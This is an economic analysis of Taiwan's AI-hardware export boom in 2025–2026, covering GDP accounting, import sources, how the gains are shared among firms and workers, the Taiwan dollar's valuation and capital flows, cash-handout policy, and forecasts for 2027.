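Taiwan's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, gives a separate check on the estimate. It was $920.1 billion in 2025, or $39,489 per person, according to the *Taiwan Wirtschaftsbericht* (2026) from WKÖ, Austria's chamber of commerce. Taiwan's statistics agency, DGBAS, expects $46,767 per person in 2026. If the population is stable, GDP would grow by about $170 billion.

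DGBAS also expects goods exports of $938.6 billion in 2026, about $298 billion more than in 2025. If exports produced all of the extra GDP, Taiwan would keep 57 percent of the rise in exports. The true share should be lower, since some of the extra GDP comes from businesses that serve the home market. This ceiling is approximate, because a weaker Taiwan dollar reduces the US dollar value of the rest of the economy, but it is consistent with the estimate of a third to a half.

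### What is Taiwan importing more of?

Electronics account for most of the growth in imports. *Taiwan Imports Jump in August* (Coloma, 2026) reports that imports of ICT products rose 108.6 percent in August 2026 from a year earlier and those of electronic components rose 62.6 percent. Mineral products rose 38.4 percent, chemicals 16.8 percent and machinery 12.3 percent.

Machinery and electrical equipment, a group that includes electronics, made up 48.0 percent of imports in 2024 and 58.3 percent in 2025, according to ING's *Taiwan's 2025 trade surplus nearly doubles amid AI-driven demand* (2026). By July 2026 its share had reached 66.7 percent. Imports have become concentrated in much the same industries as exports.

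The next table combines Coloma's growth rates for August with the central bank's figures for April 2025 to May 2026. The change in share is relative to the previous twelve months.

| Source of imports | Growth, August 2026 (percent) | Share of imports (percent) | Change in share (points) | Electronics in what Taiwan buys there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60.2 (with Hong Kong) | 22.0 | +0.2 | Components 33 percent, ICT products 18 percent |
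| Southeast Asia | 77.6 | 16.1 | +2.6 | Components 25 percent, ICT products 28 percent |
| South Korea | 47.7 | 15.8 | +2.9 | Components 79 percent, mainly memory |
| Japan | 24.4 | 12.3 | −0.5 | |
| United States | 35.9 | 11.0 | −0.2 | |

China and Hong Kong together supplied 21.1 percent of Taiwan's imports in August, or about $12.7 billion. That was about $4.8 billion more than a year earlier, and the rise made up about a quarter of the total increase in imports. So although Taiwan's exports have shifted toward the United States, its exporters still rely heavily on Chinese parts.

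South Korea has gained the most share because of memory. According to ETtoday, Taiwan ran a record $42.2 billion trade deficit with South Korea in the first eight months of 2026, $40.3 billion of it in memory. The memory deficit equaled 7 percent of Taiwan's exports. Part of that deficit reflects higher prices, and some of the memory went into phones and laptops, but memory from South Korea is still the largest single foreign cost visible in the trade figures.

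Over the same months Taiwan had a surplus of $140.7 billion with the United States, slightly more than its surplus with the whole world. The surplus with the United States was $150 billion in all of 2025. Beatrice Tsai of the finance ministry pointed out that this surplus and the deficit with South Korea have both widened greatly over three years, and described the three economies as an "iron triangle" in semiconductors. When a manufacturer in Taiwan installs Korean memory in a server and ships the server to Texas, the memory's value adds to Taiwan's surplus with the United States, though a Korean company earned it.

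### Why are computers coming in?

Taiwan, one of the world's main server exporters, is doubling its imports of ICT products. Some of these imports may go into the servers it exports, because the category also covers server boards, graphics cards and other equipment that a Taiwanese factory can install in a rack.

*8月出口824億美元創新高 年增率41%連34月正成長* (張, 2026) reports that the finance ministry sees the international division of labor in the AI supply chain, and exporters' demand for inputs, as the main drivers of chip and ICT product imports. Many Taiwanese electronics companies make boards and other parts in China and Southeast Asia, so part of this trade is probably between their own factories. The ministry also cited higher prices for memory and crude oil, according to ETtoday.

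Imports of ICT products doubled in August, and exports of them climbed steeply in September and October, as we would expect if assemblers were importing parts and shipping finished racks a few weeks later. This is weak evidence, though, because import growth is erratic. *Taiwan Imports Growth Strongest Since 2010* (Coloma, 2026) reports growth of 18.8 percent in July and 254 percent in January.

Some of the imported machines stay in Taiwan. In December 2025 the central bank expected Taiwanese and foreign companies to build AI infrastructure there in 2026, which requires servers and network equipment. Chip factories and offices need computers too. The rise in ICT equipment among August's capital goods imports could reflect these purchases, but customs may well classify a server as capital equipment even when the importer plans to upgrade it and sell it abroad.

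Other machines may leave Taiwan almost unchanged, as re-exports, and Taiwan earns only the fee for storing, testing or reselling them. The monthly totals don't separate these machines from parts that go into Taiwanese racks, so there is no good way to estimate their number.

Goods also come back to Taiwan after processing abroad. When the central bank calculated each country's share of Taiwan's imports, it excluded goods that had originated in Taiwan. A likely example is a chip made by TSMC, packaged and tested by a contractor in Malaysia, and installed in a server by a Taiwanese firm. Customs counts the chip as an export when it first leaves, as an import when it returns, and as part of another export when the server ships. Total exports therefore include the chip's value twice, although Taiwan earned it only once.

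### How exports raise GDP

GDP can be calculated by adding up spending and subtracting what came from abroad:

GDP = household consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The GDP formula subtracts imports because its other items, such as exports, include foreign goods. If a firm imports a $100,000 memory module and exports it in a server, exports include the $100,000, and subtracting imports removes it. Imports therefore don't reduce GDP by themselves. Trade adds to GDP directly only through net exports, meaning exports minus imports.

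GDP can also account for American designers' profits more accurately than the customs surplus does. Under international accounting rules, goods count as traded when ownership passes between a resident and a non-resident, wherever the goods are. Nvidia's sale of a processor to a Taiwanese server maker should therefore count as an import even if the processor never leaves Taiwan.

Economic growth rates are adjusted for inflation, so higher memory prices don't raise them directly. In the third quarter of 2026, goods exports rose 44.63 percent in US dollars, but real exports of goods and services rose less than half as fast. Real imports grew almost as fast as real exports, by 20.12 percent in the first official estimate.

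Net exports could still add a lot to growth because Taiwan exports more than it imports. Suppose an economy with a GDP of $100 exports $80 and imports $60, which is close to Taiwan's proportions. If exports then grow 21.1 percent and imports 20.1 percent, exports add $16.9 and imports subtract $12.1, raising GDP by about 4.8 percent. DGBAS first estimated the actual contribution at 4.94 percentage points and later revised it to 4.84.

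Total growth in the quarter was 14.39 percent. Investment, which here includes changes in companies' inventories, contributed 6.41 points, more than net exports did. Household and government consumption contributed the rest, about 3.1 points.

When TSMC imports a $100 million machine, investment rises by $100 million and net exports fall by $100 million, leaving GDP unchanged. Adding imported parts to inventories has the same effect. Imports of capital equipment rose 58.72 percent in Taiwan dollars in the third quarter, and those of semiconductor equipment rose 36.04 percent. Much of the 6.41 points therefore consists of foreign goods that the formula subtracts from net exports, so the figure does not show that investment mattered more than exports.

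Companies are investing largely because they expect to export. The central bank said in March that private investment and exports move closely together because shortages of key components lead manufacturers to build more factories. Foreign demand for AI hardware therefore accounts for more of Taiwan's growth than the 4.84 percentage points that net exports contributed.

### How fast is the economy growing?

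Taiwan's economy grew 8.76 percent in 2025, according to 卡優新聞網's *全年經濟成長衝11.05％ 上揚力道創39年來最強* (2026). The trade surplus nearly doubled that year to $157 billion, and ING called it the biggest boost to growth. In 2026 the economy has grown faster, by 15.44 percent in the first quarter and 13.31 percent in the second.

Forecasters have repeatedly had to raise their estimates for the year.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected growth in 2026 (percent) |
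|---|---|---|
| Central bank | December 2025 | 3.67 |
| Central bank | March 2026 | 7.28 |
| Central bank | June 2026 | 9.45 |
| Taiwan Institute of Economic Research | July 2026 | 10.38 |
| DGBAS | August 2026 | 11.05 |
| Taiwan Institute of Economic Research | November 2026 | 12.34 |
| DGBAS | 27 November 2026 | 13.28 |

The central bank's June forecast assumed that growth would slow to 6.5 percent in the second half, partly because the second half of 2025 had been strong. The third quarter alone made that forecast look far too low. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026) reports that growth of 13.28 percent in 2026 would be the fastest since 1978, when it was 13.56 percent.

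The two November forecasts differ mainly over the fourth quarter. The institute expected GDP growth of 7.35 percent for that quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026), while DGBAS expects 10.42 percent. That gap accounts for about 0.8 of the 0.94 percentage points between their full-year estimates. They largely agree on export growth after inflation, which the institute puts at 23.75 percent and DGBAS at 23.96 percent. For private investment, the institute forecasts growth of 13.17 percent and DGBAS 14.90 percent.

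DGBAS expects goods imports to grow 53.91 percent in the fourth quarter and goods exports 47.88 percent, both in US dollars (卡優新聞網, *經濟成長率大幅上調 今年破13％明年6.51％*, 2026). Imports already grew faster than exports in October. The surplus can still widen because exports start from a higher level, but in October the rise in imports equaled about 82 percent of the rise in exports, compared with 71 percent in January to August.

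## Who in Taiwan gains from the boom, and who does not?

The largest gains have gone to the owners and employees of chip and electronics companies and, through taxes, to the government. Most other workers have gained only a little. After inflation, median regular pay for Taiwanese full-time employees rose about 1.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026, while the economy grew about 14 percent.

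### Profits, bonuses and shareholders

TSMC's profit of NT$763 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was 68.7 percent higher than a year earlier. Technology profits were already growing faster than others in 2025, when pre-tax profits rose 33.7 percent at listed electronics companies and 12.86 percent at all listed companies, according to Chuang (2026), in *Lawmakers debate wealth-sharing policies*. Given TSMC's size, electronics companies very likely earned more than 38 percent of all listed profits in 2024. If so, combined profits at the other listed companies fell in 2025.

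Employees of the listed electronics companies received an average pay rise of 10 percent in 2025, far more than most Taiwanese got. Their employers' profits grew more than three times as fast, so owners gained more than staff. Labor's share of Taiwan's GDP had already fallen to a record low of 43.1 percent in 2024. TVBS links the decline to the economy's shift toward chipmaking, where machines account for much of the cost.

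Bonuses are the main way the boom reaches employees. TSMC's board approved NT$206.14 billion in bonuses and profit sharing for 2025, up 46.6 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Outside TSMC, ordinary Taiwanese remain detached from its bonuses, Taiwan's 10% growth* (2026). Micron, an American memory maker with factories in Taiwan, is paying production staff there 35 to 68 months of base salary for its 2026 financial year. CommonWealth Magazine's *Micron’s Pay Packages Show Just How Wide Taiwan’s AI Wage Gap* (2026) puts the average cash pay of an entry-level engineer at $91,800, or about NT$2.9 million. The median Taiwanese full-time employee earned about a fifth as much in 2025, NT$602,000, according to 林's *男女薪資差距逾10萬！去年全時勞工年薪中位數60.2萬、平均80.6萬* (2026). Micron's payout may not last, because it reflects an exceptional year for memory prices.

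Foreigners own well over half of TSMC, so much of the profit that counts as Taiwanese value added belongs to people abroad. Foreign investors' Taiwanese shares, bonds and bank deposits were worth nearly $1.9 trillion at the end of May 2026, according to Taipei Times' *Foreign exchange reserves grow more* (2026). That was about twice Taiwan's 2025 GDP.

Taiwanese shareholders have also gained, but wealth was already very unequal before the boom. In 2021, the richest fifth of households had an average net worth of NT$51.33 million, about 67 times that of the poorest fifth. Rising share prices have probably widened the gap since then, because poorer households own few shares.

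### Jobs and pay

The chip industry employs about 300,000 people, less than 3 percent of Taiwan's roughly 11 million workers. The wider information and electronics industry accounts for about 7 percent of jobs and 85 percent of economic growth, according to Taiwanese government figures cited in Xinhua's *Taiwan's K-shaped economy fuels calls to discard DPP's economic decoupling from mainland* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media, and the article argues for closer ties with China, but the growth figure is plausible because two technology categories made up 93 percent of the rise in exports.

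In a "K-shaped" economy, some industries and people do well while others stagnate, like the diverging arms of the letter K. The official pay data support part of this description. The table uses figures from Newtalk's *受僱員工前9月月薪成長2.93% 創26年同期次高* (2026) and Xinhua. Regular pay excludes bonuses and overtime, while total pay includes them. The inflation-adjusted rates for full-time employees are calculated using inflation of about 1.9 percent, the rate implied by the official figures for all employees.

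| January to September 2026 | NT$ per month | Growth (percent) | Growth after inflation (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median regular pay, Taiwanese full-time employees | 41,120 | 3.36 | about 1.4 |
| Average regular pay, Taiwanese full-time employees | 52,100 | 3.21 | about 1.3 |
| Average total pay, Taiwanese full-time employees | – | 4.54 | about 2.6 |
| Average regular pay, all employees | 49,152 | 2.93 | 0.98 |

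These raises are good by Taiwanese standards but small compared with the growth of the economy. The increase in median full-time pay was the largest since the series began in 2020, and real total pay for all employees grew at its fastest rate in 11 years. A statistics official credited yearly minimum-wage increases and employers' willingness to raise pay.

Median regular pay grew slightly faster than the average, so higher earners did not pull further ahead in regular pay. The same may not be true of total pay, because bonuses made average total pay grow faster than average regular pay, and the monthly data give no median for total pay. The annual median for total pay rose 2.80 percent in 2025, or about 1.1 percent after inflation.

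From January to September, 69.97 percent of employees earned less than the average regular wage, the highest share on record for those months. Critics often cite this figure, but it is a rather poor measure of who benefits from AI because it also depends on how many people work part-time. Among Taiwanese full-time employees, the share earning less than the average has fallen for two years in a row.

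Pay also differs a lot by industry. In the first quarter, average regular pay was NT$57,710 in electronic component manufacturing and NT$34,524 in hotels and restaurants. Finance had the highest median regular pay in the first nine months, at NT$59,900, so the boom isn't the only source of these gaps.

Unemployment was only 3.3 percent in December 2025, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Macroeconomic Brief* (2026), although officials noticed a mild rise in unpaid leave in retail, hotels and restaurants. Most people outside technology have jobs, but many of those jobs pay poorly.

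### Household spending and housing

Retail sales fell 0.2 percent in 2025 after nine years of growth. AmCham Taiwan attributes the decline to cautious households, weak car sales and a cooling property market. TechNews, drawing on an article in *The Economist*, reported in June 2026 that Taiwanese households still consumed far less than those in developed countries.

Household spending seems to have picked up in 2026. Household and government consumption together contributed about 3.1 percentage points to economic growth in the third quarter. A contribution this large would be hard to explain if households had kept cutting back.

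Some local businesses are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Xinhua describes closed shops at Alishan, a mountain resort that had just over 70,000 visitors in July 2026, less than half as many as a decade earlier. A restaurant owner there said most visitors now travel individually. The chip industry is a less likely cause than the loss of Chinese tour groups after relations between Taipei and Beijing worsened.

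Housing sales fell about 25.5 percent in Taiwan's six largest municipalities in 2025, as banks tightened mortgage lending and homes became less affordable. But The Star's *Silicon riches, salary struggles* (2026) reports that property prices and household debt were still rising in July. Higher prices benefit homeowners and hurt people trying to buy a first home. Rents were also among the fastest-rising consumer prices in 2025.

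### Has the boom reached other industries?

The evidence that growth is narrow was stronger in 2025 than it is now. That year, officials described the gap between technology and industries such as petrochemicals, plastics and basic metals as increasingly structural. By July 2026, Academia Sinica (2026), Taiwan's national research academy, said exports from traditional industries were gradually recovering. Figures from 黃, 何 and KGI show that orders and exports have mostly improved since then.

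| Industry | Earlier in 2026 | Most recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Base metals | Orders up 24.3 percent in July | Orders up 29.7 percent in September |
| Machinery | Exports up 10.8 percent in July | Exports up about 35 percent in October |
| Machine tools | Exports down about 2 percent in January to September | Exports up 18.5 percent in October |
| Plastics and rubber | Exports down in August | Orders up 11.4 percent in September |
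| Optical products | Orders down 10.6 percent in July | Orders down 5.6 percent in September |
| Textiles | Exports down 9.1 percent in July | Exports down again in August |

AI demand explains some of this growth, especially in metals and machinery. Machinery exports are on course to pass their 2022 record of $34.8 billion. But the table shows only export values. Copper and oil have become more expensive, so a metal or plastics firm can report higher sales without producing more or earning more on each order. One good month is also weak evidence that machine tools have recovered.

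Traditional exports had fallen sharply before this recovery. Storey writes in *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy* that exports other than semiconductors and AI servers have dropped 40 percent since 2022. He blames fierce Chinese competition and the difficulty of matching technology firms' wages. After such a fall, growth of about 11 percent outside the two technology categories in the first nine months of 2026 would still leave these exports about a third below their 2022 level, although the two figures cover somewhat different goods.

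Some of these firms also have little room to cut prices. Wu, of the machine-tool maker Litz Hitech, said in The Star's *Taiwan's two-speed economy* (2026) that a 15 percent US tariff was nearly three times his company's profit margin. He also complained that the Taiwan dollar was strong against the yen, the won and the euro. Critics, however, accuse Taiwan of keeping its currency undervalued.

### How the surplus affects the currency

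The Taiwan dollar was weaker at the end of September 2026 than a year earlier, even though Taiwan's trade surplus came to about $188 billion in January to October 2026. A large surplus would normally push a currency up. A US dollar was worth about NT$29.9 in the third quarter of 2025 and, judging by the conversion in Focus Taiwan's *KMT proposes NT$20,000 universal cash handout* (2026), about NT$31.9 at the end of September 2026.

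The link from exports to the exchange rate has several steps:

1. A foreign customer pays a Taiwanese exporter, usually in US dollars.
2. The exporter uses some of those dollars to pay foreign suppliers. These payments don't affect the exchange rate, because nobody buys or sells Taiwan dollars.
3. To pay wages, taxes and local suppliers, the exporter sells US dollars for Taiwan dollars, which pushes the Taiwan dollar up.
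4. Other people in Taiwan need US dollars. Importers pay bills with them, and life insurers buy American bonds. When they sell Taiwan dollars to get them, they push the currency down.
5. If exporters still offer more US dollars than others want, the Taiwan dollar rises, unless the central bank buys the extra dollars and adds them to its reserves.

A country that earns more abroad than it spends there has to build up foreign assets. Exporters, insurers or the central bank can hold them, and the currency can stay weak for years if one of these groups keeps buying them.

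### What exporters did with their dollars in July

Exporters received $55.6 billion through banks in July 2026 and immediately converted only $1.08 billion, or 1.9 percent, into Taiwan dollars. The table is based on *Summary Statistics* (2026), from Taiwan's central bank.

| July 2026 (billion US dollars) | Received by exporters | Paid by importers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged for Taiwan dollars | 1.08 | 4.72 | −3.64 |
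| Kept or paid in foreign currency | 54.53 | 42.33 | +12.20 |
| **Total** | **55.61** | **47.05** | **+8.56** |

Export receipts through banks exceeded import payments, but importers bought $3.64 billion more foreign currency with Taiwan dollars than exporters sold for them. The immediate effect of these exchanges was to push the Taiwan dollar down slightly. Export receipts were 64.7 percent higher than in July 2025, but the amount exporters sold for Taiwan dollars rose only 0.9 percent because they at first kept almost all the extra money in foreign currency.

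Some of the 98 percent of export earnings not sold directly still becomes Taiwan dollars later. If an exporter deposits its dollars in July and sells them in August, the central bank does not add that sale to the "sold" figure. Direct sales over the first seven months came to $6.57 billion, roughly the size of TSMC's bonus pool for 2025. Exporters also had to pay ordinary wages, taxes and local suppliers, so they must have sold far more dollars later.

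The bank data also leave out a lot of trade. Customs recorded exports of $75.3 billion in July, almost $20 billion more than exporters received through banks. Some customers pay later, and companies with foreign subsidiaries can probably settle some sales abroad. The data show what exporters first do with the money that reaches banks in Taiwan, but not how much they eventually exchange.

### Is the Taiwan dollar too cheap?

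*The Economist* argued in November 2025 that Taiwan had kept its currency weak for decades to help exporters. It estimated that the Taiwan dollar was 55 percent undervalued against the US dollar, using its Big Mac index, which compares hamburger prices across countries and adjusts for income. In the magazine's view, the policy reduced what Taiwanese people could buy, pushed up house prices and increased financial risks.

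Taiwan's central bank rejected the claim the next day, the Taipei Times reported. Its longer reply, *Statement Regarding The Economist’s Piece “The Hidden Risks in Taiwan’s Boom”*, argues that the price of one product cannot show the right exchange rate. A similar comparison of iPhone prices makes the Taiwan dollar look 17.1 percent overvalued. The bank is right that hamburger prices are weak evidence, since they depend heavily on local rents and wages.

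The central bank also says that it both buys and sells dollars to limit sharp movements in the currency. It bought a net $39.1 billion in 2020 and sold a net $32.2 billion from 2022 to 2024. Those sales are evidence against a policy of always holding the currency down. But these figures omit 2021 and 2025, when critics say the bank bought dollars heavily.

The bank also argues that the exchange rate does not drive exports. In the first 11 months of 2025 the Taiwan dollar rose 3.0 percent against the US dollar and Taiwan's exports grew 34.1 percent, while the Korean won fell 4.3 percent and South Korea's exports grew only 2.9 percent. This is good evidence that AI demand mattered far more than the currency, but it doesn't show that the currency was at the right level, because exports could have boomed at a different rate too.

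A stronger case against the bank concerns life insurers. *Taiwan's Backdoor Currency Manipulation*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that Taiwanese insurers hold about $700 billion in foreign-currency assets but owe only about $200 billion on policies in foreign currency. The other $500 billion or so backs policies in Taiwan dollars, so the insurers lose money if the Taiwan dollar rises.

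Insurers can protect themselves by hedging, which in effect means borrowing US dollars to balance the dollars they own. Between 2019 and 2025 they spent more than NT$1.6 trillion on hedges, which exceeded their combined net income. New accounting rules let them spread exchange-rate losses over the life of a bond, which gives them less reason to hedge. The large insurers cut the hedged share from 61 to 52 percent during 2025.

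To end a hedge, an insurer buys US dollars with Taiwan dollars, which weakens the Taiwan dollar. Cutting the hedged share of $500 billion by 10 percentage points means buying about $50 billion, which has the same effect as a large purchase by the central bank. The effect on the currency is fairly clear, but the rule's intent is uncertain. CFR calls weakening the currency this way "backdoor currency manipulation" and says it was quite possibly a large part of the rule's purpose. The regulator's stated purpose was to present insurers' finances more accurately.

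The arrangement also exposes insurers to losses if the Taiwan dollar rises. CFR puts their unhedged position at $230 billion to $235 billion after the 2025 cuts, so a 10 percent rise would cost them about $23 billion. This gives the authorities another reason to resist a sharp rise.

Machine-tool makers and the critics can both be right, because a currency can be cheap against the US dollar and expensive against others. By the central bank's figures, the Taiwan dollar gained 13.1 percent against the currencies of Taiwan's trading partners between 1998 and October 2025, while the yen lost 18.8 percent on the same measure. A weak yen hurts a firm that competes with Japanese toolmakers much more than one that makes AI servers.

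### Late 2026: money flows out

The central bank supported the currency for much of late 2026. Its reserves fell for three months in a row, to $589.6 billion at the end of November. The table combines reports from the Taipei Times; Focus Taiwan (*Taiwan's forex reserves dip below US$600 billion on intervention*, 2026, and *Forex reserves return to US$600 billion mark on market intervention*, 2026); EconoTimes (*Taiwan’s Foreign Reserves Fall Below $600 Billion in Second Monthly Drop*, 2026); and 品傳媒 (*11月外匯存底5,896.38億美元月減67.99億 外資匯出350億美元創單月新高*, 2026).

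| End of month, 2026 | Reserves (billion US dollars) | Central bank's action during the month |
|---|---|---|
| May | 605.1 | Bought and sold in roughly equal amounts |
| June | Below 600 | Acted to limit the US dollar's rise |
| August | Back to the 600 mark | Acted to stop the US dollar from falling further |
| October | 596.4 | Intervened, without giving a breakdown |
| November | 589.6 | Sold US dollars to steady the market |

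The changes in direction of monthly reserves fit the central bank's description of two-way intervention. They do not show whether the bank resists rises in the Taiwan dollar more strongly than falls, because reserves also change with interest income and the value of other currencies.

Foreign investors moved a net total of about $35 billion out of Taiwan in November, a record for one month and more than October's trade surplus. About $10 billion had left by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Central Bank Governor Puts Outflows Near $10 Billion Since Nov. 1* (2026), and the currency weakened even on days when share prices rose. The selling grew later in the month as technology shares fell worldwide. Eugene Tsai, head of the central bank's foreign exchange department, linked the fall to the US midterm elections, uncertainty over tariffs and news about Nvidia.

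Reserves fell by only $6.8 billion in November, so other sellers of US dollars, presumably including exporters, must have met most of the investors' demand. Tsai said supply and demand were moving toward balance in early December, as exporters sold more dollars and outflows did not grow noticeably.

The value of foreign investors' holdings fell from about $1.74 trillion at the end of October to $1.55 trillion a month later. The $35 billion outflow explains less than a fifth of that fall, and lower share prices probably account for most of the rest. The remaining holdings equal 263 percent of the central bank's reserves, so another wave of selling could put heavy pressure on the currency even while exports are strong.

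### What has the government done?

President Lai Ching-te proposed in August to pay everyone NT$10,000, or about $314. He said many people in services, traditional industries and small businesses had not shared equally in the gains (Knight, *Taiwan Will Pay Every Resident an AI Dividend of NT$10,000*, 2026). The payment would cost NT$235.7 billion (Focus Taiwan, *Universal NT$10,000 cash handout to be included in 2027 budget*, 2026), or about 6 percent of the planned central government budget. Taiwan made similar payments of NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 in 2025.

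The government plans to fund the payment entirely from higher tax revenue linked to technology, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Sends NT$3.92 Trillion 2027 Budget to Committee Review* (2026). Knight attributes most of the extra revenue to TSMC, which is plausible. TSMC's third-quarter profit was about NT$311 billion higher than a year earlier. If the company pays a sixth of its pre-tax profit in tax, it would owe about NT$62 billion more for that quarter, and four such quarters would cover the payment.

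The NT$10,000 payment is about a quarter of the median regular monthly pay of full-time employees. It means more to low earners, since it is about a third of median monthly pay in personal and repair services but only a sixth in finance. But a single payment does little about a pay gap that widens again whenever bonuses are paid. The payments to the whole country add up to only slightly more than TSMC's bonus pool for 2025.

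The main opposition party, the Kuomintang, wants to pay NT$20,000 per person from surplus tax revenue, which would cost about NT$471 billion. Lawmakers have also debated other ways to share the gains. The budget went to committee on 27 October. The parties disagree mainly about the amount, so some payment in 2027 seems likely.

Support for other industries has focused more on tariffs than on AI. In 2025 the government set aside about NT$93 billion to help exporters facing American tariffs, with measures including loans, research grants and efforts to find new markets. In February 2026 the minister who heads the National Development Council, the government's planning agency, rejected the term "K-shaped" and argued that traditional industries were transforming rather than declining. The autumn's orders for machinery and metals partly support his view, but textiles and the weaker machine-tool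 makers have yet to show a lasting recovery.

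## How long can the growth last?

Taiwan's exports will probably keep growing in 2027, but at less than half of 2026's rate. Chang Chien-yi, president of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, said in November that buyers had already placed many of their orders for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Chip Executives Expect AI Demand to Hold Amid Nvidia Inquiry* (2026).

Export orders, which include goods that Taiwanese firms will make abroad, set a record every month from July to October 2026. The table's order figures come from Focus Taiwan for July, Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's export orders hit record high in August, surge over 70%* (2026) for August, 黃 for September, and 鍾's *10月外銷訂單金額1238億美元再創新高 11月利空不斷仍看旺* (2026) for October.

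| Month of 2026 | Export orders (billion US dollars) | Growth from a year earlier (percent) | Customs exports (billion US dollars) | Exports as a share of orders (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 97.94 | 61.9 | 75.30 | 77 |
| August | 102.96 | 71.4 | 82.40 | 80 |
| September | 114.21 | 62.4 | 87.22 | 76 |
| October | 123.8 | 78.3 | 96.76 | 78 |

Orders from January to October totaled $943.02 billion, according to DIGITIMES. That is about $57 billion short of $1 trillion, and October's orders alone were more than twice that gap, so the total almost certainly passed $1 trillion in November.

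### How well do orders predict exports?

The evidence is rather weak that export orders indicate shipments over the following one to three months, as the Taipei Times says they do. *台灣出口訂單與出口關聯性之探討*, a study from the early 2000s by 吳中書 and 陳建福, found that orders and exports tend to move at the same time, and that production abroad could not by itself explain the gap between the two in most industries.

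The last recovery fits their result. In October 2023 orders fell 4.6 percent to $52.9 billion, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Export Orders in October 2023* (2023). Exports fell 4.5 percent that month, then began their present run of growth in November. Orders didn't begin a steady run of growth until March 2024, since the Taipei Times counted October 2024 as the eighth month in a row. Anyone who waited for a steady rise in orders would have noticed the recovery four months late.

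Exports still tracked orders closely in the second half of 2026, staying between 76 and 80 percent of the same month's orders. In 2025 they were about 86 percent of the year's orders, which the Taipei Times puts at $743.73 billion. A growing backlog of unfilled orders is a more likely explanation for the drop than more production abroad, because the share of orders that firms planned to fill from foreign factories fell over the year to September. If a backlog is the reason, exports could hold up for some months after new orders weaken.

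The firms have not been good at predicting their orders. In the September survey, 81.8 percent expected October's orders to match September's, and of the rest, slightly more expected a fall than a rise. Weighted by value, their answers produced an index of 50.5, barely above the 50 that means no change, but orders then rose 8.4 percent.

### The record of official forecasts

Each month, the finance ministry forecasts the next month's exports and the economic ministry forecasts the next month's orders. Most of the forecasts in the table were too low. The 2025 figures come from the Taipei Times, except November's result, which comes from Liu. The finance ministry forecast growth of 35 to 40 percent for November 2025, which the table converts into dollars.

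| Forecast | Range (billion US dollars) | Result (billion US dollars) | Result compared with the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, September 2025 | 64 to 66 | 70.22 | 6 percent above |
| Orders, October 2025 | 68.6 to 70.6 | 69.37 | Within the range |
| Exports, November 2025 | 55.4 to 57.4 | 64.0 | 11 percent above |
| Orders, December 2025 | 72 to 74 | 76.2 | 3 percent above |
| Exports, August 2026 | 76.6 to 78.9 | 82.40 | 4 percent above |
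| Orders, August 2026 | 97 to 99 | 102.96 | 4 percent above |
| Exports, September 2026 | 77.0 to 80.3 | 87.22 | 9 percent above |
| Exports, November 2026 | 94.2 to 96.7 | Due on 9 December | – |

Private forecasters did no better. The broker KGI expected orders to grow 18.6 percent in March 2026, and the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey was 44.1 percent, but orders grew 65.9 percent. KGI's *預估 4 月外銷訂單年增 35.4%，提前拉貨等利多消退，預期訂單將由高點回落* (2026) then predicted that orders would fall from March's $91.1 billion as early buying faded. Orders instead stayed near that level, averaging about $90.7 billion a month from April to June, and then rose 15.8 percent in the third quarter.

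If November's exports beat the top of the ministry's forecast range by as much as August's and September's did, they will total $101 billion to $105 billion. This is only a guess, because the ministry may have corrected for its earlier underestimates. The top of its November range is already just below October's record.

The finance ministry has also raised its expectation for the whole year. In August, Beatrice Tsai said that exports might pass $850 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's exports could top US$850 billion in 2026* (2026). 何 reports that by November the ministry expected more than $900 billion. If November's exports come in at the bottom of the forecast range, December's would need to be only about $48 billion for the year to reach $900 billion, half of what Taiwan exported in October.

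All these forecasts were made while demand was rising, so their record is little help in judging whether the ministries would spot a downturn. A method that underestimates growth when demand is rising could easily miss a downturn and then produce forecasts that are too high.

### What if exports simply stopped rising?

If Taiwan's exports stayed at October's $96.76 billion in every month of 2027, they would total $1,161 billion. That would still be 23.7 percent more than the $938.6 billion that Taiwan's statistics agency, DGBAS, expects for 2026. About three-quarters of the increase would come in the first half of the year, because the 2026 figures used for comparison rise from quarter to quarter.

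| Quarter | Exports in 2026 (billion US dollars) | Exports in 2027 at October's level (billion US dollars) | Growth (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 195.8 | 290.3 | 48 |
| Second | 220.9 | 290.3 | 31 |
| Third | 244.9 | 290.3 | 19 |
| Fourth | 277.1 (forecast) | 290.3 | 5 |
| **Year** | **938.6** | **1,161** | **24** |

In October 2027 growth would be zero, even though Taiwan would be exporting as much as in its record month. A falling growth rate in 2027 therefore won't by itself show that demand for AI hardware has weakened. The dollar value of monthly exports will be a better guide.

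DGBAS forecasts exports of $1,113.5 billion in 2027, up 18.63 percent, according to 卡優新聞網. That averages $92.8 billion a month, 4 percent less than in October 2026, so the forecast is less optimistic than it sounds. Matching 2026's growth of about 46 percent would take roughly $1,375 billion, or nearly $115 billion a month. The agency expects real exports of goods and services to grow 11.67 percent, so it probably assumes that export prices will keep rising, though much more slowly than in 2026.

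Forecasts for the whole economy also point to slower growth.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected GDP growth in 2027 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitch Ratings | July 2026 | 4.8 |
| DGBAS | August 2026 | 6.04 |
| Taiwan Institute of Economic Research | Late 2026 | 6.45 |
| DGBAS | November 2026 | 6.51 |

Fitch's forecast, which DIGITIMES reports, is lower mostly because it is older. At the time, the agency expected growth of 9.4 percent for 2026, while DGBAS now expects 13.28 percent. Taiwanese forecasters have also made large revisions. Between August and November, DGBAS nearly doubled its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, from 5.37 to 10.42 percent, as 黃 reports.

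The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research names four uncertainties for 2027: raw material and energy prices, trade policy, the exchange rate, and inflation with interest rates (三立新聞網, *台經院2027年景氣預測 2隱憂成經濟拖累*, 2026). How much the cloud companies spend probably matters more for exports than any of these.

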